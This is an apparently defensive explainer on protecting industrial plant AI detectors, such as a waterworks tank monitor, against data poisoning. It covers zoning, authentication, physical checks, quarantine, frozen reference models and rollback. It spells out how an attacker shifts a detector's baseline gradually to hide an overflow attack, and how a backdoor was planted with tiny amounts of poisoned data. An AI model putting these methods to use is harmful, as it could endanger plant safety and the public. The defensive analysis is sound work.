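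A plant that found a poisoned model might not tell anyone. Control Global's *Why do cybersecurity organizations refuse to identify control system cyber incidents?* argues that companies disclose very few incidents in control systems. When they do disclose one, they give little detail. Ginter and colleagues could not tell from 65% of the public reports in 2025 how the attack had affected operations. There is also no agreed format for reporting attacks on AI, although *A taxonomy for reporting and describing AI security incidents* (2024) tries to provide one. Public collections such as the AI Incident Database rely largely on news reports, so they can't include a case that nobody outside the plant knows about.

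A rough calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose a plant has a 20% chance of noticing that its model is corrupted, a 25% chance of then tracing the corruption to an attacker, and a 20% chance of publishing the result. These figures are invented. Together they give each poisoning a 1% chance of becoming public. With n separate poisonings, the chance that none of them becomes public is:

0.99^n

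The chance that no case would be reported is 90% for ten poisonings, 37% for 100 and below 1% for 500. The lack of reports would therefore be almost no evidence about whether ten plants had been victims, weak evidence against 100, and strong evidence against 500. Ransomware criminals announce themselves, so comparing public cases of the two attacks exaggerates how rare poisoning is.

Attackers' motives and skills are better evidence that model poisoning is rare. Most attackers want money or publicity, and many of those who try to damage a plant don't understand its process well enough. Neither reason applies to a state that has already studied its target.

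## Which defences work without stopping production?

A plant can install most defences against model poisoning while it runs, because they act on copies of the data or on the model and do not change the control loop. The main exceptions are changes to sensors and controllers. No single measure protects every route to the model, so a plant needs several along the path from device to model. These measures supplement patching, a tight detection threshold, a detector that tolerates some false records and, in federated learning, a robust aggregation rule.

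In the table, "recommended only" marks measures that agencies or security specialists advise but apparently nobody has tested against poisoning in a published experiment.

| Defence | Can the plant keep running during installation? | Evidence against poisoning |
|---|---|---|
| Network zones | Mostly, but a new firewall between controllers cuts their connection for a while | Recommended only |
| One-way data export | Yes | Recommended only |
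| Authenticated readings | Yes from gateway to historian, often not from sensor to controller | Recommended only |
| Independent sensors and physical checks | Yes for checks on recorded data, but a new sensor may need a stop | Partly tested, in simulations of federated learning |
| Quarantine of new data | Yes | Recommended only |
| Frozen reference model | Yes | A related method tested on network traffic |
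| Stored model versions | Yes | Recommended only |
| Limits on commands | Yes for a separate check, but a change to the controller's program may need a stop | Recommended only |

### Zones and one-way export

ISA/IEC 62443 is a series of international standards for securing industrial control systems. Engineers who follow it divide a plant into zones, groups of equipment with similar security needs, and connect the zones through controlled links called conduits. Scott Reynolds, a past president of the International Society of Automation, explains in Food Engineering's *Control AI Access in the OT Environment* that equipment can then communicate only where the owner explicitly allows it. At the waterworks, the tank's sensor and controller might be in one zone, the historian in another and the computer that trains the detector in a third. The controller may send readings to the historian, but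 an office laptop can't send commands to the controller.

Zones make it harder for an intruder to reach the sensor, and harder to get from the sensor to the historian's stored records. But the historian has to accept readings from the tank, so a captured sensor can still send it false values along a permitted route. For poisoning, that makes Reynolds too optimistic in thinking that a plant that follows the standards should have little risk from AI built into its control software.

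Engineers can often create zones one production line at a time by changing the settings of existing network equipment. Installing a new firewall between two controllers that depend on each other usually has to wait for a planned stop.

One-way export protects the plant from the computers that use its data. CISA and its partner agencies prefer designs in which the plant pushes data out and the AI system has no standing connection back in. The strictest version uses a one-way gateway, which the Siemens advisory recommends for historians. The gateway protects the controllers, but it doesn't stop false readings from passing through, and the exported copy of the data needs its own protection.

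The gateway also blocks useful traffic, so a new version of the detector, a recommended setpoint or the shared model from a federation has to enter the plant some other way. If engineers carry it in on a USB drive, they bring back the risks of removable media. Installing the gateway is easier, because engineers can build the new export path beside the old one and then switch over, with at most a short gap in the exported records.

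### What authentication proves

An authenticated reading carries proof of where it came from. The sensor or gateway holds a secret key. It combines the key with the reading, the time and a running message number to calculate a short code, and sends the code with the reading. The receiver, which has the same key, repeats the calculation. If someone with access to the cable has changed 60 cm to 64 cm, the codes differ and the receiver rejects the message. It also rejects a resent message from yesterday, because the message number is out of date.

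A matching code shows that the message came from a device with the key and that nobody changed it on the way, but not that the water in the tank is 60 cm deep. Kravchik and colleagues list four ways to falsify a sensor's data: replacing the sensor, reprogramming it, influencing it from outside and sending false data over its connection. Authentication stops false data on the connection and replacement sensors that lack the key. But a reprogrammed sensor still has the key and can calculate a valid code for any number the attacker chooses.

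A warmed temperature probe also sends valid codes with its misleading values. *Resilient Linear Classification* (2017) gives forged satellite-positioning signals as an example of the same problem. The receiver works correctly but reports the wrong position, so the paper argues that cyber defences alone can't protect training data.

Many old sensors and controllers have no spare capacity for authentication, so adding it between them often means installing new hardware and stopping production. A gateway can instead add an authentication code to the data it copies to the historian, without changing the control loop. The code protects the data only from the gateway onwards. If someone falsifies a value between the sensor and the gateway, the gateway still gives it a valid code.

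Stored records need separate protection. Engineers can calculate a fingerprint of each day's records soon after they arrive, keep it on another computer and compare it with a new one before training. If an intruder has altered the records in the historian since then, the fingerprints will not match. Production can continue during this process, but the comparison cannot detect values that were already false when they arrived.

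### Checking readings against the tank

To find out whether an authentic reading is true, a plant has to compare it with something else. One option is a physical law. Water doesn't appear or vanish, so the change in a tank's level has to match the difference between inflow and outflow:

change in level = (inflow − outflow) / surface area of the tank

Suppose the tank has a surface of 2 m², so that 1 cm of depth is 20 litres, and about 5 m³ of water flows through it every hour. An attacker makes the reported level rise by 1 mm a second, as in one of the SWaT attacks. After a minute the level seems to be 6 cm higher, an increase of 120 litres that the flow meters did not record. A 1% error in the meters would account for less than one litre of this.

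The same check misses slow poisoning. If the attacker raises the false level by 1 cm over a week, the missing volume is only 20 litres. In that week 840 m³ passes through the tank, so a 1% meter error is 8,400 litres. The check is still useful because it can catch the sudden false report that the poisoning was meant to hide. It uses a fixed formula, so an attacker can't retrain it. But an attacker who also controls the flow meters can make all the readings agree.

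An independent measurement of the level itself works better against slow poisoning. In the example of the simple tank detector, the attacker starts by reporting a level 5 cm too high. If a worker checks the tank's glass gauge once a week and it is accurate to 2 cm, the difference is visible in the first week. CISA and its partners similarly suggest training staff to check a model's output against alternative sensors, including human senses.

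A second electronic sensor helps only if the attacker can't reach it too, so one of the same make on the same cable adds little. A sensor from another maker with its own connection is better, and a gauge with no network connection is better still.

Operators can check recorded data without stopping production. They can also install some sensors while the plant runs, such as flow meters that clamp onto the outside of a pipe. A sensor that needs a hole in a pressurised tank has to wait for a shutdown.

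### Holding new data back

In a quarantine, engineers hold new readings in a separate store until they release them for training. The delay gives the engineers time to correct the incident log, compare the sensor with the gauge readings and find out whether anyone has broken into a device. If they discover a break-in before release, they can keep the false readings out of training.

How much a quarantine helps depends on how quickly the plant discovers intruders. If the chance of discovery is 5% a week, the plant has a 19% chance of discovering a break-in before the first false readings are released from a four-week quarantine, and a 74% chance with a 26-week quarantine. Twenty-six weeks is close to the 185 days that intruders spent, on average, in the preparatory phase of past incidents. But with a 26-week quarantine, a plant that changes with the seasons would train its summer model on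 winter data.

Statistical tests on the waiting data can find crude errors, such as duplicated records or impossible jumps. They are weaker against careful poisoning, because Tsuboi and colleagues showed mathematically that an attacker with enough knowledge can falsify readings without changing their anomaly score.

Alarms for concept drift are also a poor guide to whether data has been poisoned. Nwokoye and colleagues ran one, EDDM, on classifiers for IoT network traffic. For one decision tree, it went off 13 times with clean training data, 13 times with 40% of the labels flipped and 10 times with all of them flipped. An engineer could not have told the clean data from the poisoned data from the number of alarms alone.

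### A reference that never learns

A frozen reference model is a copy of the detector that the plant trains once, on data it trusts, and never retrains. The working detector continues to adapt. Both receive every new reading, and the reference model raises an alarm if a reading differs too much from what was normal in the trusted data.

Against the simple tank detector, the attacker always reports 5 cm above the current mean, and each retraining raises the mean by 1 cm. After k retrainings, the report is 5 + k cm above the original mean. Suppose the plant allows a total drift of up to 10 cm. The reference then raises an alarm as soon as

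5 + k > 10

which first happens at k = 6.

| Retrainings so far | Current mean, above the original | Attacker's report, above the original | Adapting detector | Frozen reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 cm | 5 cm | Accepts | Accepts |
| 5 | 5 cm | 10 cm | Accepts | Accepts |
| 6 | 6 cm | 11 cm | Accepts | Alarm |
| 35 | 35 cm | 40 cm | Accepts the planned attack | Alarm |

With weekly retraining, the alarm comes after six weeks, while the attack would have needed 35 weeks. An attacker who knows the limit can avoid the alarm by stopping at 10 cm. They then can't hide a 40 cm attack, but smaller attacks remain possible.

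However, comparing readings with a frozen reference also sets off the alarm when the drift is real. Suppose the normal level rises by 1 cm a month because the operators are storing more water for a growing town, and ordinary readings vary by up to 3 cm around the mean. In the eighth month the highest readings are 11 cm above the original mean, and the alarm goes off although there has been no attack. An engineer then has to find out why the level has changed and, if the reason is genuine, freeze a new reference.

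Each new reference also lets an attacker shift the mean further before the next alarm. If the engineer assumes that every alarm is real drift and resets the reference to the current mean, the attacker needs five resets, after the 6th, 12th, 18th, 24th and 30th retrainings, to get the 40 cm attack accepted. The alarm is therefore useful only if someone checks the level at the tank before resetting the reference.

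The autoencoder that Kravchik and colleagues tested has a fixed limit of a different kind. Its last layer keeps it from learning to reconstruct a reading far beyond the normal range, however many poisoned samples it is trained on. The limit doesn't help when the false value is a normal level reported at the wrong time. The researchers also retrained the model on a random mix of old and new data instead of mostly recent data. The attacker then needed more poisoned samples, but the overall findings didn't change.

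*Analyzing and Mitigating Poisoning Attacks on Flow-Based Intrusion Detection* (2026) is the closest recent test of a trusted reference. Spelter, Loevenich and colleagues planted a backdoor in a network traffic classifier by poisoning as little as 0.001% of its training records (ten in a million). The classifier still did almost as well on clean data, so an ordinary accuracy test would not have revealed the backdoor.

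To find the backdoor, researchers trained a second network of the same design on a small set of trusted data. For each input, such as connection duration, they searched for the smallest change that made most attack traffic pass as harmless. They ran the search on both networks and ranked the inputs by how much the results differed. When the backdoor used connection duration, that input ranked first with a score of 1.07, and the next scored 0.67.

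Spelter and colleagues write that the poisoned input always scored clearly higher than the others, but one of their examples contradicts this. When the backdoor used the total time between returning packets, that input scored 0.889, while an unpoisoned input scored 0.914. An engineer would still have found the poisoned input near the top of the list. The test used general network traffic and a backdoor with a fixed trigger, so it provides little evidence about a plant detector that drifts slowly. It does suggest that a small set of trusted data is worth keeping.

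### Keeping old versions and old data

Engineers need stored copies of every version of a model so they can return to an earlier one after an attack, though storing them does not prevent attacks. Each stored version should include the parameters, the detection threshold, the scale of each signal, the test results and a list of the exact records used in training. With that list, engineers can find every version trained on a particular sensor's data from a particular week.

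The training data is worth keeping too, and it rarely takes up enough space to justify deleting it. SWaT records 51 values a second. At eight bytes per value, that is about 35 megabytes a day, or 13 gigabytes a year, which fits on a cheap memory card. A plant recording 10,000 signals at the same rate would produce about 2.5 terabytes a year. The copies should be stored where the historian's ordinary accounts can't change them.

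A plant also needs a separate, trusted test set, because a bad model will get good results if its training and test data come from the same contaminated export. *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems* calls for integrity controls on training data but leaves tests of defences to future work.

### Limiting what a model may command

If poisoned data gets past all these checks, the plant can still limit the harm. Michael Hoffman, who wrote the 2026 SANS report, recommends putting checks between an AI system and the controller, according to Help Net Security. These would reject setpoints outside the equipment's limits, restrict how fast a setpoint can change, flag values outside the normal operating range, and require a person to approve changes that affect safety.

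Suppose a model sets the target level for the tank. The plant allows targets from 50 to 70 cm and changes of at most 2 cm an hour. If a poisoned model outputs a target of 100 cm, the check rejects it. If it outputs 70 cm when the current target is 60 cm, the change is allowed but takes five hours, which gives an operator time to ask why. The limits don't stop a model from wasting energy within the permitted range. They also don't apply to a detector, which sends only alerts.

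A separate computer can apply these limits without stopping production. An intruder who bypasses that computer also bypasses the limits, so it is safer to put them in the controller as well. However, changing the controller's program may have to wait for planned maintenance. Before applying the limits, the owner must know that the model can send commands. Help Net Security reports that an AI platform, a cloud host and an automation vendor may all be involved, and that none of them documents whether the combined system can control equipment.

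### The guidance of December 2025

In joint guidance published on 3 December 2025, CISA, Australia's ASD and seven other agencies tell owners to protect plant data from deliberate or accidental poisoning, and to include poisoning when they analyse possible attacks on their AI systems.

Much of the agencies' advice on data concerns control and access. Owners should know where their training data is stored, decide who may view or change it, and find out how AI vendors use it. For data going to business networks, the agencies recommend one-way transfer and "audited staging buffers", which are intermediate stores that record what passes through. They want these buffers to keep an AI system from becoming a permanent route into the plant, but a plant could also use them to quarantine data. In its summary, the NSA (2025) also advises owners to adopt AI only where the benefits clearly outweigh the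 risks.

The agencies want operators involved in critical decisions and advise against letting AI control equipment without human oversight. They say large language models "almost certainly should not" make safety decisions. They also recommend logging a model's inputs and outputs, which would help engineers work out when a poisoning happened.

Owners should set performance and safety thresholds below which the plant returns to ordinary automation or manual control. They should also know the plant's normal, safe state so they can tell when to restore a backup, and they should plan in advance how to bypass or replace a failed AI system. New systems should be tested on separate equipment before they reach the live plant.

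The agencies leave the hardest part of defending against poisoning to the operators. Right after advising owners to watch for manipulation, they tell them to keep refining models with new plant data, but they don't explain how to check that data first, how long to hold it back, how much drift to allow or how to decide whether an old model is clean. For more detail on data, they refer readers to separate guidance, including a joint document on AI data security.

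The agencies write that software safety thresholds can shift from fixed setpoints to anomaly detection as a plant's processes mature. This could make poisoning easier, because an attacker can move a learned threshold by poisoning its training data, which wouldn't affect a fixed setpoint. A plant that adopts anomaly detection should therefore keep its fixed limits as well.

### Recovering a clean model

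Suppose the waterworks retrains its detector at the end of every week on the latest 12 weeks of data. In week 40, engineers discover that an intruder controls the gateway that forwards the tank's level readings. They have to isolate or replace the gateway before they repair the model, or the new model will learn from false data too.

To date the first corrupted data, the engineers compare the gateway's log with the weekly gauge readings. The earliest intruder login in the log is from week 22, but older entries are gone. The gauge readings agree with the sensor until week 18 and differ by 5 cm from week 19. The engineers use the earlier date and, to leave a margin, treat everything after week 17 as suspect. They can also run the frozen reference on the old records to see when the readings began to depart from normal, though real drift can make that date less certain.

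The last version of the model trained only on trusted data dates from the end of week 17. The engineers check its fingerprint and install it as a temporary replacement. It is 23 weeks old, so it will probably raise more false alarms than usual.

**Retraining.** The new training set combines trusted records from before week 18 with readings from the repaired gateway. The engineers leave out the false levels because the true ones are hard to reconstruct. They should also be careful with the other signals from those weeks. The flow and pump records are genuine, but they don't show normal operation, because the controller was acting on false levels.

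**Testing beside the live model.** The new detector receives the same live readings as the temporary one, but its alerts go only to a log. The engineers compare the two for at least one full production cycle. They also test the new detector on the separate trusted set and on simulated attacks, including the overflow the intruder may have been trying to hide.

To switch over, the engineers redirect the operators' screens to the new detector's alerts and keep the old version ready in case of trouble. The pumps and controllers continue to run throughout because the detector only reads data.

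### When rollback fails

Rollback is only a temporary fix if the device is still compromised. The restored detector may raise an alert immediately if the sensor still reports a level 40 cm too high. But an intruder can return to true readings, wait until the engineers are satisfied and start again from an error of 5 cm.

A plant cannot roll back if it has deleted its clean versions and records. If the waterworks had kept only the last ten versions, the oldest would date from week 30 and would already contain false readings. If it had also kept only 12 weeks of data, it would have no clean records from before the break-in. The engineers would then have to rely on fixed alarm limits while they collected new normal data. SWaT's normal recording took seven days, but a plant with seasonal demand might need months to cover its usual range.

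Spelter and colleagues describe an alternative for a model whose training data is missing. Engineers find the parts of the network that react most strongly to the backdoor's trigger, switch them off one by one until the backdoor stops working, then briefly train the network on clean data. Spelter and colleagues cite earlier work in which such models recovered up to 99% of their performance on poisoned inputs. But the method requires finding the trigger, and a detector that has gradually learned an incorrect baseline for normal behaviour may have no trigger to find.

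Some recoveries require stopping production, usually because of the compromised device and not the model. If the intruder took over the only controller for the tank's pumps, engineers can't safely reinstall its software while it runs the process. If they can't rule out changes to a safety controller, they have to stop production until they have checked it. A plant may also have to stop if it has lost its only trustworthy measurement of a dangerous pressure or temperature.

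A poisoned model alone forces a plant to stop only if the plant can't run without it. If the model chooses setpoints, operators can normally switch to fixed values and accept a lower yield. If it inspects parts through a camera, the line can keep running if people inspect the parts instead, or if the plant holds back its products until someone has checked them. CISA and its partners warn that staff who rely on AI may lose the skills to run equipment by hand. If they do, a fault in the model alone could stop production.
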